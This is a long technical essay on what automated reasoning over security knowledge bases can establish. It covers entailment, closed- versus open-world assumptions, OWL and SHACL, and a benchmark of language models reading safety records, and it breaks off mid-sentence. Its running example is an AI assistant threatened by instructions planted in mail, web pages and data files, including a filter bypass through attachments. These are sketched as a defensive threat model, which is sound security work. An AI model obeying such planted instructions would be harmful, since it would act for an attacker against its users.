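# What automated reasoning over formalized safety knowledge can and cannot establish

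## Knowledge bases, inference and the claims at issue

Automated reasoning is the use of computer programs to draw logical conclusions from statements in a formal language. Mathematicians use it to prove theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) describes how a program named EQP settled whether every Robbins algebra is a Boolean algebra, a question that Alfred Tarski and many of his students had failed to answer. Security engineers apply similar methods to computer systems. They write down a system's components, what could go wrong with it and which defences are in place, and a program works out the consequences. *Structuring Security* (Lourenço, Adão and colleagues, 2025) surveys cybersecurity work of this type going back to 2003.

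The same method can be used for AI systems. It is appealing because a program can compare long lists of threats and defences, maintained by different teams, without skipping an entry. The difficulty is in interpreting the output. A result of "all threats covered" may be correct about the two lists, yet an operator may learn little from it about whether the system is safe to run.

### Threats and defences as logical statements

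A knowledge base is a set of facts and general rules written in a formal logic. A fact is about particular named things, such as the fact that a certain filter is installed. A rule applies to everything of a kind and has an if-part and a then-part. Facts and rules are both axioms, meaning they are assumed to be true rather than derived. A database also stores facts, but a knowledge base comes with a reasoner, a program that derives new facts from the stored ones (Ławrynowicz, 2024, *A Knowledge Engineering Primer*).

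*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes an early system from Princeton that separates facts about a computer network from general rules about attacks. The facts cover which machine runs which program, which programs have known bugs, what each bug allows, and which machines can send traffic to which. One rule is roughly that if a program has a bug that lets a remote attacker take over its privileges, and the program listens on a network port that a malicious party can reach, then that party can run any code on the machine with the program's privileges. The rule covers any bug of this kind, so a new bug report only adds a fact. On a real network with seven hundred users, the tool found that an outsider could exploit a bug in the libpng library to reach the users' files, and the administrators patched it.

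A small invented example makes the parts easier to see. An AI assistant has a mail reader, a web browser and a code runner. Its operator keeps a threat catalogue, which is the list of threats that the knowledge base names, with three entries:

- t1: an attacker plants instructions in mail, and the assistant obeys them;
- t2: an attacker plants instructions in a web page, and the assistant obeys them;
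- t3: secrets leak out through code that the assistant runs.

The operator has put a filter on the mail reader, which counters t1, and a sandbox around the code runner, which counters t3. (A sandbox is a closed environment that cuts running code off from the rest of the machine.) Nobody has recorded a defence against t2. As facts, this comes to:

```
threat(t1)            threat(t2)          threat(t3)
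installed(filter)     installed(sandbox)
counters(filter, t1)  counters(sandbox, t3)
```

A fuller version would also record which tool each threat enters through, but the rule for coverage does not need it. In words, the rule is that a threat is covered if some installed defence counters it. In logic:

∀t ∀d ( threat(t) ∧ installed(d) ∧ counters(d, t) → covered(t) )

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". With t1 for t and the filter for d, the if-part requires threat(t1), installed(filter) and counters(filter, t1). The facts include all three, so covered(t1) follows. They also include threat(t3), installed(sandbox) and counters(sandbox, t3), so covered(t3) follows. For t2, the only other catalogued threat, there are two defences to try, but the facts contain neither counters(filter, t2) nor counters(sandbox, t2), so covered(t2) does not follow.

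"Covered" here means only that the catalogue has an entry and that the records match at least one installed defence to it, regardless of how well that defence works.

### Entailment and the reasoner

In logic, a model of a knowledge base is a situation in which all its axioms are true. This sense of "model" is unrelated to AI models. A knowledge base entails a statement if the statement is true in every model of the knowledge base. The assistant's knowledge base entails covered(t1), because any situation in which the facts hold and t1 is uncovered would break the rule.

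The knowledge base entails neither that t2 is covered nor that it is uncovered. Every axiom holds for an assistant whose browser has no protection, which leaves t2 uncovered. Every axiom also holds if the operator has installed a page filter that covers t2 but forgot to record it. An example from the University of Miami shows that even a true statement may not follow from the premises. Socrates had a beard, but "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" do not entail this, since both could be true of a clean-shaven Socrates. The answer a program should give about t2 therefore depends on how it treats a missing fact.

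Entailment is a relation between statements, while derivation is something a program carries out step by step. Logicians write Γ ⊨ α when the axioms Γ entail the statement α, and Γ ⊢ α when a derivation leads from Γ to α. Two properties connect them:

- A reasoner is sound if it derives only entailed statements: whenever Γ ⊢ α, also Γ ⊨ α.
- A reasoner is complete if it derives every entailed statement: whenever Γ ⊨ α, also Γ ⊢ α.

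Soundness means that no deduction goes from true premises to a false conclusion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Classical Logic*, 2000). The encyclopedia's entry on automated reasoning ranks soundness above completeness because an incomplete program only misses some truths, whereas an unsound one can produce falsehoods from good information. The entry also warns that both are properties of the abstract calculus, which programmers nearly always alter when they implement it, so they have to take care to preserve soundness and completeness.

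In security work, the seriousness of a missed derivation depends on the question. If an operator asks which threats are covered, a missed derivation causes a needless alarm. Someone investigates t3, for example, and finds that the sandbox already covers it. If a network administrator asks which attacks are possible, as with MulVAL, a missed derivation means that an attack goes unreported, which can make the network look safe.

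Neither property protects against a false axiom. Suppose the assistant's filter inspects the text of each message but ignores attachments, and an attacker puts the instructions in an attachment. Then counters(filter, t1) is false of the real filter, but the reasoner still derives covered(t1), and the assistant obeys the attacker. The reasoner is still sound, since covered(t1) follows from what it was given. Rechecking the derivation would not reveal the false axiom.

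A consistency check, one of the standard reasoner services that Ławrynowicz lists, would not find the false statement about the filter either. Such a check looks for axioms that cannot all be true together, and this statement contradicts nothing else in the knowledge base. Contradictory axioms cause a different problem. Because no situation makes them all true, in classical logic they entail every statement, including both "t2 is covered" and "t2 is not covered".

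The MulVAL network provides a real example of a conclusion that rests on an assumption about people. The administrators' workstations had four known bugs: the libpng bug and three in the operating system's kernel that only someone who already had access to the machine could exploit. Because Ou and colleagues treated the users as trustworthy, the tool found no further violation once the administrators had patched libpng, so they could leave the kernel bugs unpatched and avoid a reboot. That is good advice if the users are trustworthy, but a single user with a grudge or a stolen password would make the assumption false and the advice wrong without changing the tool's output.

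Many axioms of this sort come from hand-written tables that few people look at. Brazhuk (2023), in *A set of semantic data flow diagrams and its security analysis*, converted the configuration files of 180 applications into diagrams that a reasoner could process. The conversion used a manually compiled dictionary that, for example, classifies a service that opens port 80 as a web server. Brazhuk notes that this dictionary strongly influences everything derived from it. Brazhuk also leaves out network traffic between an application's own components, considering it more secure than traffic from outside. Checks on such choices seem to be rare. Lourenço and colleagues cite a 2020 review of fifty cybersecurity ontologies (formal vocabularies for the things and relations in a field), which found that few had been explicitly validated.

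### Families of formalism

This work uses four families of language, which differ in what an author can express, how they handle missing information, and how much computation they require.

Datalog is the simplest, with programs that consist of facts and if-then rules like the one for coverage. The engine applies all the rules to the facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats until a round produces nothing new, as *Distributed Datalog at Scale with Worst-Case Optimal Joins* (2026) describes. In the assistant example, the first round adds covered(t1) and covered(t3), the second adds nothing, and the engine halts. The result is the unique smallest set of facts that contains the input and obeys every rule, as *Rule Rewriting Revisited* (2026) defines it. Repetition matters more in MulVAL, where attacks come in stages. In one simulated case, an intruder takes over the web server, uses it to take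 over the file server, and then tampers with programs that the workstations load from the file server.

Description logics are the basis of the web ontology language OWL. Their vocabulary consists of concepts (classes of things), roles (relations between two things) and individuals. The coverage rule becomes a statement that one class lies inside another:

Threat ⊓ ∃counteredBy.InstalledDefence ⊑ CoveredThreat

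In English, any threat that at least one installed defence counters is a covered threat. The sign ⊑ works in one direction only. A full definition, under which a threat with no installed defence is not covered, requires an equivalence (≡). Cauli, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-deployment Security Assessment for Cloud Services Through Semantic Reasoning*, translated fifteen publicly available configurations for Amazon's cloud into a description logic and tested each against fifty security properties. Of the 750 checks, 142 failed. They also used the reasoner to trace data through a sample configuration in which a store of customer data wrote its logs to a second store, the second store sent notifications to a topic, and the topic e-mailed the developers. Given axioms that logging and notifying are both flows of data and that flows chain together, the reasoner inferred that data could travel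 from the customer store to an outside address, although no single entry in the configuration links the two.

Answer set programming adds a form of negation that Datalog in its basic form lacks. An author can write that a threat is uncovered if it is in the catalogue and the program does *not* derive that it is covered:

```
uncovered(T) ← threat(T), not covered(T)
```

The program now concludes uncovered(t2) for the browser, but that conclusion disappears once somebody records an installed page filter that counters t2. In the standard forms of the three other families, new axioms never cancel an old conclusion. An answer set is, roughly, a set of conclusions that supports itself, meaning that the rules derive exactly that set when everything outside it is treated as not derived. A program can have one answer set, several or none. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019)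 gives the pair of rules "q if not p" and "p if not q", which has two answer sets, one containing only p and the other only q. A program of this kind entails a statement only if the statement is in every answer set, so this one entails neither p nor q. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) explains that the language has a separate, stronger negation for statements that an author knows to be false.

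First-order logic is the most expressive of the four. It allows "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there exists" in any combination. Tarrach, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) used it in *Threat Repair with Optimization Modulo Theories* to describe threats to a smart home. One of their formulas is true if a web server logs data without encrypting it. Another is true if a mobile phone connects to a web server that keeps no log. Switching logging off removes the first threat but creates the second, whereas encrypting the data removes the first without creating the second. Their program searches for the cheapest change of settings that makes all the threat formulas false.

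### Four claims

Someone who reads the output of any of these programs may come away believing one of four different things:

1. The conclusion follows from the axioms.
2. Every catalogued threat has a defence.
3. Every real threat has a defence.
4. The remaining risk is acceptable.

Whether a conclusion follows from the knowledge base depends only on logic, and a sound reasoner can establish that it does. For the assistant, covered(t1) and covered(t3) both follow, and they would still follow if the mail filter were useless.

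The claim that every catalogued threat has a defence is about the actual assistant. The knowledge base does not currently support that claim, because of t2. If the operator adds a page filter to the browser and records that it counters t2, the reasoner derives covered for all three entries. For the claim about the assistant to follow, the axioms behind the three derivations must also be true: the filters and the sandbox exist, they are switched on, and each counters what the catalogue entry describes. The smart-home program produces results of this type. When Tarrach and colleagues obtain a solution with a repair cost of zero, the system as modelled contains none of the threats that their formulas define, but the calculation does not cover threats for which nobody wrote a formula.

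The claim about every *real* threat needs something more, an exhaustive list, which is a list of threats that leaves out no real one. Imagine that an attacker hides instructions in a data file that the code runner opens. This is neither mail nor a web page, and it is not a leak of secrets. The knowledge base has no name for it, so no derivation will ever flag it as uncovered. Ou and colleagues were alert to the problem, since a network without known bugs today may have one tomorrow. They had MulVAL invent bugs and rerun the analysis with them. On a network of a thousand machines with twenty kinds of program, trying every single hypothetical bug took 12 seconds, and trying every pair took 273. This makes the analysis less dependent on the list of known bugs, and for a firewall design it is a useful test. The invented bugs still have to be of a kind that the rules describe, however, and the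 rules had nothing on bugs that only expose or corrupt data. Even among bugs already on record the tool could reason about only 169 of 202 for Red Hat Linux, or 84 percent. (That figure is the share of known bugs whose effects the rules could represent, which is a different thing from the share of threats with a defence.)

The assistant's knowledge base cannot establish whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Residual risk is the probability and severity of the harm that remains once the defences are in place, and calling it acceptable supposes that somebody has decided how much is too much. The knowledge base contains no probabilities, severities or threshold. The fact counters(filter, t1) is the same whether the filter stops almost every planted instruction or only half of them. An assistant with higher coverage can even be riskier than one with lower coverage. For example, an assistant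 with a weak defence against each of its three threats and access to a company's payroll has full coverage, but may be far too dangerous to run. Another assistant has no defence against t2, so it covers only two of the three threats, but a sensible operator might well accept the risk because it holds no secrets and opens only pages that the operator wrote.

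## What a missing fact means under open-world and closed-world reasoning

The assistant's records match no defence to t2, the threat from instructions planted in a web page, but they don't show whether one exists. A reasoner needs a fixed policy for such gaps, and there are two standard ones.

### Two ways to read a gap

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines the closed-world and open-world assumptions by comparing a real knowledge base with an imaginary ideal one, which contains every true statement about its subject. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement missing from the real knowledge base is also missing from the ideal one, so it is false. Under the open-world assumption, the ideal one may or may not contain it, so its truth is unknown. The paper's example is a short entry on Marie Curie that lists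 only Polish citizenship. If a user asks whether Curie was an Australian citizen, a closed-world program answers "no" and an open-world program answers "unknown". The "no" is correct, but the closed-world program would also answer "no" if asked about French citizenship, which Curie held and the entry omits.

Where a program derives facts from rules, "missing" has to mean "not derivable". Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the closed-world assumption its exact form on this basis. Take a knowledge base KB and collect the negation of every elementary statement that it does not prove:

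neg(KB) = { ¬P(c) : KB ⊬ P(c) }

Here P is a predicate, such as "covered", and c is one or more named individuals, such as t2. An open-world answer is whatever follows from KB alone, and a closed-world answer is whatever follows from KB and neg(KB) together. Closing the world therefore amounts to adding axioms, often very many, that no author wrote.

Reiter wanted to avoid having to record negative facts explicitly. One of the paper's examples has four teachers, three students and four records of who teaches whom. Two of the teachers teach student B. If a user asks who does *not* teach B, the open-world answer is an empty list, because no record rules anybody out. The closed-world answer is the other two teachers, as most people would expect. Getting that answer under the open-world reading would require entering the negative facts by hand, and even this small example has eight.

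The closed-world rule assumes complete knowledge of the subject, as Reiter pointed out. He thought most applications could meet this condition, and gave the example of an airline's database. If it has no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, there is no such flight. Razniewski and colleagues add the examples of company staff records and university enrolment. In these cases the record is almost what makes the fact true, since nobody becomes a student without signing up. But an attack can work whether or not anyone has catalogued it.

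### The assistant under the open reading

Database researchers often represent missing information as a set of possible worlds, each a full description of how things might be, given the records. *Uncertainty Annotated Databases* (2019) calls an answer certain if it appears in all of these worlds and possible if it appears in at least one. A knowledge base's possible worlds are its models, so its certain answers are the ones it entails. For the assistant, covered(t1) and covered(t3) are certain. Both covered(t2) and its negation are possible, so an open-world reasoner reports "unknown" for t2.

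Now suppose that the operator records a page filter against t2, so that each of the three threats is covered. One might expect the general statement to follow as well:

∀t ( threat(t) → covered(t) )

It does not. The facts name three threats, but no axiom excludes a fourth, so in some models there is another threat and nothing counters it. To close the gap, the operator needs an axiom that the list is exhaustive:

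∀t ( threat(t) → t = t1 ∨ t = t2 ∨ t = t3 )

With this axiom, every threat must be one of the three, and all three are covered, so the general statement follows. *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) describes a broader version, the domain closure assumption, under which the individuals named in a database are the only ones that exist. Someone has to assert either assumption, because the other records do not imply it. The question of what evidence could justify the assertion is separate.

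The axiom can also fail in a way that is easy to overlook. Suppose a tester discovers the attack through a data file that the code runner opens, and adds it as threat(t4), but forgets to update the exhaustiveness axiom. Because OWL does not assume that different names refer to different things, an OWL reasoner infers that t4 must be another name for t1, t2 or t3, and concludes that t4 is covered. This inference is sound, so a consistency check would find a contradiction only if the author also stated that the four names refer to four different threats.

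### The assistant under the closed reading

Go back to the original records, without the page filter. They do not prove covered(t2), so Reiter's rule adds ¬covered(t2), and t2 is uncovered.

Programs rarely include all the negated statements. Many instead use negation as failure, a rule that infers "not P" when every possible proof of P fails (Clark, 1978, *Negation as Failure*). For t2, the search for a proof fails with both the filter and the sandbox, so the program reports that t2 is not covered.

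Failing to prove something is not usually a reason to deny it, so the rule needs a justification. Clark's is that the author of such a database implicitly means more than the facts and rules state. Each "if" stands for "if and only if". Written out for the assistant, the completed database is:

- threat(t) ↔ t = t1 ∨ t = t2 ∨ t = t3
- installed(d) ↔ d = filter ∨ d = sandbox
- counters(d, t) ↔ (d = filter ∧ t = t1) ∨ (d = sandbox ∧ t = t3)
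- covered(t) ↔ threat(t) ∧ ∃d ( installed(d) ∧ counters(d, t) )

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", and further axioms state that different names refer to different things. Ordinary logic can now prove that t2 is not covered. If it were, some installed defence would counter it, but the filter counters only t1 and the sandbox counters only t3. Clark showed that any negative conclusion reached by negation as failure also follows logically from the completed database. Jaffar et al. (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for programs made of simple if-then rules.

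The first line of the completed database is the axiom that the list of threats is exhaustive. Under open-world reasoning, an author has to write that axiom explicitly, and a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind it. Closed-world reasoning builds in the assumption, so once the operator records the page filter, the program reports that every threat is covered without anyone having to claim that the three listed threats are the only ones.

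Negation as failure is slightly weaker than Reiter's rule, because a search for a proof may never end. Suppose the records state that the browser is safe if the mail reader is, and that the mail reader is safe if the browser is. A simple search for a proof that either one is safe loops forever, so it never fails and never returns an answer. Under Reiter's rule, both safety claims are false because neither has a proof. A Datalog engine that works forwards from the facts avoids the loop and gives the same result as Reiter's rule.

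As in answer set programming, a new fact can overturn a closed-world conclusion. Suppose the operator records the page filter on Tuesday, and the program reports that every threat is covered. On Wednesday the tester adds t4, and the program no longer draws that conclusion. There is no contradiction, and the program followed its rules correctly on both days. But the assistant did not change, and an attacker could have used the data file on either day. Anyone who copied Tuesday's result into an approval document would have no warning that it no longer held.

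### How closure can contradict itself

Reiter also found that closing the world can wreck a perfectly consistent knowledge base. Let the only axiom be "A or B". It proves neither A nor B, since either could be the false one. The closed-world rule therefore adds "not A" and "not B", which gives

{ A ∨ B, ¬A, ¬B }

No situation makes all three true.

Security records can easily contain such statements. After a leak, an investigator might establish that a secret left the assistant either by mail or through the code runner, but be unable to tell which. Since neither route can be proved, closure adds that the secret took neither, which contradicts the investigator's finding. The knowledge base is then inconsistent and entails every statement, including that t2 is covered.

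Reiter proved that this contradiction cannot arise in a consistent knowledge base whose axioms are all Horn clauses. A Horn clause is roughly a fact, a rule with a single conclusion, or a plain denial. The assistant's facts and coverage rule are Horn clauses, but the investigator's report is not. A later variant, the generalised closed-world assumption, handles such cases by treating a statement as false only if it is false in every minimal model, meaning every model in which as little is true as the axioms allow. "A or B" has one minimal model in which only A is true and another in which only B is true, so neither is treated as false.

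Another of Reiter's theorems shows that purely negative statements make no difference to closed-world answers in a consistent Horn knowledge base. Suppose a tester establishes that the sandbox does not stop t2 and records ¬counters(sandbox, t2). The program gives the same answers as before, so it treats a defence that failed its test like one that nobody tested, although the operator has good reason to treat them differently.

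### Cautious about defences, incautious about threats

Under the closed-world reading, if the operator forgets to record the page filter, the program reports t2 as uncovered, and someone inspects the browser and finds the filter. If the tester instead forgets to record t4, the program reports that every threat is covered, so nobody inspects the browser.

Both results came from the same rule, which treats unrecorded things as absent and so makes a program underestimate whatever it has no record of. The program erred on the safe side in the first case because a defence counts in favour of the conclusion "every threat is covered", and on the dangerous side in the second because a threat counts against it.

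Other facts sort themselves in the same way:

| What nobody recorded | What the program assumes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The page filter on the browser | The browser has no filter | Needless alarm |
| That the sandbox also counters t2 | The sandbox does nothing against t2 | Needless alarm |
| The attack through a data file | There is no such attack | Missed threat |
| A connection between two machines | No traffic can pass between them | Missed attack route |
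| A way round the mail filter | The filter has no weakness | False report of coverage |

The missing connection matters for tools like MulVAL. The last row needs a rule with an exception:

```
covered(T) ← threat(T), installed(D), counters(D, T), not bypassed(D, T)
```

The revised rule cancels a defence's coverage when there is a known way round it. The mail filter in the example ignores attachments, but until somebody records that as a bypass, the program treats the filter as having none. Treating missing facts as false is therefore cautious when the missing fact is a defence, but can overstate protection when it is a bypass.

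The open-world reading avoids the false reassurance, but as Razniewski and colleagues note, it can never yield the answer "no" from positive facts alone. A reasoner using it would not report t2 as uncovered even if the operator knew that the list of installed defences was complete.

### Closing only what the records fully cover

Local closure is a compromise that applies the closed-world reading only to predicates someone has declared fully recorded and leaves the others open. The declaration needs a justification, and configuration files for cloud services provide an unusually good one.

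A cloud customer can write a file listing the storage and processing resources they want, and the provider's software creates them. *Closed- and Open-world Reasoning in DL-Lite for Cloud Infrastructure Security* (Cauli, Ortiz and Piterman, 2021) introduces core-closed knowledge bases for such files. In its running example, a file declares a storage bucket named "data", which sends its logs to a bucket named "logs". The file does not declare "logs", which is already running elsewhere and may belong to another customer.

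Cauli and colleagues use closed-world reasoning for facts about the bucket "data" and open-world reasoning for facts about the bucket "logs". The provider has yet to build "data" from the file, so all its settings must be in the file, and no outside resource can already be connected to it. Neither reason applies to "logs". The same relation, "stores its logs in", is therefore closed for "data" and open for "logs". The reasoner can still infer facts about "logs", because the provider's specifications apply to every bucket. For instance, it infers that "logs" is a bucket because "logs" receives logs.

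The questions come in two forms. A MUST query returns the things for which a statement is true in every model, which are the certain answers. A MAY query returns those for which it is true in at least one. A common security rule is that no bucket should store its own logs, and one of the public configurations that Cauli and colleagues had examined in their earlier study broke it. The corresponding query is

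MAY logsStore(x, x)

For the example, it returns "logs" but not "data", because the file shows that "data" sends its logs elsewhere, while "logs" might store its own. For protections, the analyst uses MUST instead, so a bucket passes an encryption check only if it is certain to be encrypted.

This handles uncertainty cautiously by counting any possible weakness but only certain protections. The choice can affect many checks. In the earlier study, Cauli and colleagues traced 32 of the 142 failed checks to outside resources whose configuration was unknown. The core-closed design also needs far less computation than the logic they used there, but it can't find a weakness that nobody wrote a query for.

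Suppose the specification requires every bucket to have a logging configuration, and a file declares bucket b without one. Under open-world reasoning this is not a violation, because the reasoner takes the requirement as true and infers that b has an unnamed logging configuration. Under local closure the missing entry means that b has no logging configuration, so b violates the specification. Cauli, Ortiz and Piterman (2022), in *Actions over Core-closed Knowledge Bases*, use this case to correct their 2021 consistency algorithm, which assumed that the file obeyed the specification and would have passed b. They added a separate check for this. They also show that a single command to delete the logging configuration makes a compliant bucket violate the specification, so the checks have to run again after every change.

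For the assistant, an operator who deploys everything from one file could reasonably declare "installed" fully recorded, until an engineer installs something by hand. This doesn't establish that t2 is uncovered, because the filter or the sandbox might counter it without anyone having noticed. To derive that t2 is uncovered, the reasoner also needs "counters" to be closed and the coverage rule in its "if and only if" form. A conclusion like this is guaranteed only if every record it draws on is complete. *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries* (2024) illustrates this with an Italian school database that is known to contain all primary schools, and all pupils at schools in the district of Merano. The database can therefore list every primary pupil in Merano. It can't guarantee a full list of those who are learning a language, because its language records are known to be complete only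 for learners of English.

No deployment file lists the threats, so the operator has no comparable reason to close "threat". Razniewski and colleagues also note that a full record makes sense only for a well-defined predicate. One can list all members of the United Nations, but it is much less clear what a full list of Albert Einstein's hobbies would contain, since besides the violin it might include walks and eating chocolate. Threats seem more like the hobbies. If the operator leaves "threat" open, the reasoner cannot derive that every threat is covered, which is the right result for a catalogue that may have gaps.

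### Inference in OWL and validation in SHACL

The same issue separates OWL and SHACL, two languages that people use on the same kind of data. Doing and Wisnesky (2024) explain in *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* that people usually use OWL for entailment and SHACL to check whether a particular dataset satisfies constraints called shapes. They add that people often describe SHACL as closed-world, although its exact relation to description logic is not clear.

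Suppose an operator wants to require that every threat has an installed defence. In description logic, the obvious way to write this is

Threat ⊑ ∃counteredBy.InstalledDefence

An OWL reasoner treats the line as a true statement about the world. It infers that t2 has some installed defence, without identifying which one, and the coverage rule then makes t2 a covered threat. An operator who meant to test the assistant has instead assumed that it passes. With the corresponding SHACL shape, the validator looks in the data for an installed defence linked to t2, finds none, and reports a violation, as the operator intended.

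SHACL is therefore the better tool for finding gaps in a catalogue, but its results apply only to the data it examines. A validator checks only the recorded threats, so it misses the attack through a data file. Doing and Wisnesky suggest that many apparent uses of the closed-world assumption are better understood as statements about the entries of a table. On that view, the validator's result should read "every threat in this catalogue has a recorded defence". This assumes nothing about unlisted threats, and it would remain true of the old catalogue if t4 were added later.

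### Language models as readers of safety records

A reasoner treats missing facts according to the policy its programmers built in. A language model that reads the same records has no built-in policy and may interpret the same gap differently on different occasions. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether models follow a policy stated in the prompt.

Each of the 320 scenarios contains some facts, some rules and a statement to judge. In one, a service has passed its unit tests, and a rule allows a service to go into production if it has passed its tests and has deployment approval. Approval is not in the record. The statement that the service may go into production is "unknown" under the open reading and "false" under the closed reading. Under local closure, the answer depends on whether the prompt lists "may deploy" as fully recorded. In every scenario, a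 statement is true if it can be derived from the rules and false if the record contains its explicit negation, so the policy affects only statements that meet neither condition.

With three readings for each scenario, there are 960 instances. In 192 scenarios the right answer changes with the reading. The other 128 are controls, where it stays the same because the record settles the matter. Belardinelli and colleagues ran six models three times each, and counted a scenario as correct only if the model got all three readings right. The table gives average percentages:

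| Model | All 960 instances | Scenarios whose answer changes | Local closure, answer "false" | Local closure, answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18 | 18.23 | 4.51 | 52.43 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 80.38 | 27.60 | 31.60 | 31.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31 | 68.75 | 49.65 | 100.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61 | 77.43 | 62.15 | 100.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59 | 78.47 | 56.95 | 100.00 |
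| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86 | 99.31 | 99.65 | 100.00 |

The overall scores overstate most of the models' ability. A trivial program that ignores the prompt's policy and always reads gaps the same way would score 70 percent overall, because of the controls, and zero on the scenarios whose answer changes. Llama 4 Scout scored barely higher, at 71.18 percent. But Llama 4 Maverick solved nearly everything, so the task is clear enough for a language model to do. None of the six models is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results may understate what the strongest current systems can do.

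The most common mistake was to answer "unknown" when the prompt had declared the predicate fully recorded, which made the correct answer "false". In a version of the test where the model had to approve, deny or request more information, three of the mid-ranking models made needless requests in 21 to 23 percent of the cases that called for a denial. For a safety team this is mostly a nuisance. If the list of installed defences is complete and has no page filter, a model that makes this mistake requests information about a possible filter instead of reporting that there is none.

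The opposite mistake, treating a partial list of threats or incidents as complete, is more dangerous because the model will report that there are no others. DeepSeek V4 Flash never did this in the basic test. But when Belardinelli and colleagues split the evidence between one source with a complete record of certain predicates and another with a partial record, the model treated absence from the partial source as proof of falsehood in about 30 percent of the relevant cases. Real safety records usually come from several sources, such as a vendor's advisories, an internal incident log and a threat catalogue, so a good score on a single record may not predict how well a model handles them.

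Models also made errors when the policy changed during a dialogue. In one set of dialogues, all predicates were open at first, then all were closed, and finally only some were closed. In half of these dialogues, the predicate in question was still closed at the end, so the answer should have stayed "false". Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97 percent of that half, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 4 percent.

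These prompts always stated which predicates were fully recorded, but software tools often do not. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) describes tools that return only the first page of results, or cut the list off at some maximum, without indicating that anything is missing. If a query to an incident database returns fifty entries, even a better model cannot determine from those entries whether there were exactly fifty or whether fifty is the limit. Whoever builds the interface should make it return that information too. The same work notes that memory systems for AI agents typically do not separate the time when something was true from the time when the system recorded it. A declaration that a list is complete also needs a date, because the list may have been complete in March but not in June.

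*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) compares several prompts meant to make models more careful about what a missing fact means, including one that tells the model to answer "unknown" by default and one that makes it fill in two fields about scope alongside its answer. Defaulting to "unknown" would prevent false reassurance about threats, but it would also encourage needless questions, which were already the most common error in ClosureBench.

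An alternative is to take the decision away from the model. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) proposes testing this approach on medical risk scores. A language model reads a clinical note and marks each item as present, explicitly absent or unknown, quoting the note as evidence. Ordinary code then works out which scores are still possible and asks the doctor only about unknowns that could change the result. One hypothesis is that having an "unknown" category will make the model less likely to silently turn "not mentioned" into "absent". Belardinelli and colleagues did not test an approach like this, so their results do not show how much it would help.

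For the assistant, a model would mark the mail filter and the sandbox as present and the browser's protection as unknown, unless the records explicitly ruled it out. The code would report that either two or three of the three catalogued threats have a defence, and would flag the browser's protection for the operator to check.

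## What expressive power costs in decidability and running time

The reasoner easily finished processing the assistant's three threats. An operator who wants to say more about the assistant needs a more expressive language, which can make reasoning take much longer. If the language is expressive enough, no reasoner can be guaranteed to finish.

### Decidable, semi-decidable and slow

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some procedure always halts with the right answer. It is semi-decidable if some procedure halts with "yes" whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares a semi-decision procedure to a smoke alarm, because the alarm is conclusive when it sounds but its silence doesn't rule out a fire.

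The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. If the program does stop, running it will eventually confirm this. But no program can determine correctly in every case whether another program stops. If such a program D existed, a programmer could use it to write a program G that takes a program's code and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own code as input. G then loops forever if D outputs "halts", and stops if D outputs "does not halt". When G is given its own code, D's output about G is wrong either way.

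A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program can answer every question in the class correctly. The term doesn't apply to individual questions, because for each one, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which.

A decidable question can still be too expensive to answer. Worst-case complexity measures how the time or memory needed grows with the size of the input, for the hardest inputs of each size. This section uses six classes:

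- LOGSPACE: the working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input size.
- P: the time grows polynomially, for example with the square of the input size.
- NP: a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer.
- PSPACE: the memory grows polynomially.
- EXPTIME: the time grows exponentially.
- NEXPTIME: a program can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

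A problem is complete for a class if it is one of the hardest problems in that class. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for an EXPTIME-complete or NEXPTIME-complete problem.

The complexity figure also depends on what counts as input. *Logical Conditional Preference Theories* (2015) distinguishes data complexity, where the rules are fixed and only the facts and the query grow, from combined complexity, where the rules grow too. A safety team may have a few dozen rules and a million facts, so data complexity is often the more useful guide.

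### What each language adds

Suppose the operator now lets the assistant pay invoices. For each language, the table gives a statement that the language in the row above cannot express or, for Datalog, one that a simple database lookup cannot express.

| Language | Statement | Worst case for basic reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Datalog | If data can flow from x to y and from y to z, it can flow from x to z | P-complete in the data, EXPTIME-complete overall |
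| Light OWL (the EL and QL profiles) | Every payment has an approver, even if the records do not name one | Polynomial time or better |
| OWL 2 DL | Every payment has at least two approvers | Nondeterministic doubly exponential time |
| First-order logic | Every payment has an approver who is not a colleague of the person who requested it | Undecidable, but semi-decidable |

A query must apply the flow rule repeatedly because data may pass through any number of components. A simple lookup follows only a fixed number of links, but a Datalog engine can keep applying the rule. The engine always halts because its rules cannot add new objects, so ten named components can produce at most a hundred flow facts.

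That restriction is also why Datalog cannot express the statement about approvers. In description logic it is

Payment ⊑ ∃approvedBy.Person

and from it a reasoner infers that an approver exists without having a name for that person. EL and QL, two of the three restricted versions of OWL known as profiles, allow this. The third, RL, is closer to Datalog and does not. The languages are not strictly nested, though. QL has no transitive relations, so it cannot express the flow rule.

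Full OWL 2 DL adds counting, "or" and unrestricted "not":

Payment ⊑ ≥2 approvedBy.Person

These features force a reasoner to consider cases. If the records name three approvers for a payment, the reasoner must consider that two of the names might refer to the same person. In the worst case, the number of steps grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is about four billion for n = 5 and a 309-digit number for n = 10.

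The last statement ties the payment, the requester and the approver together in a triangle:

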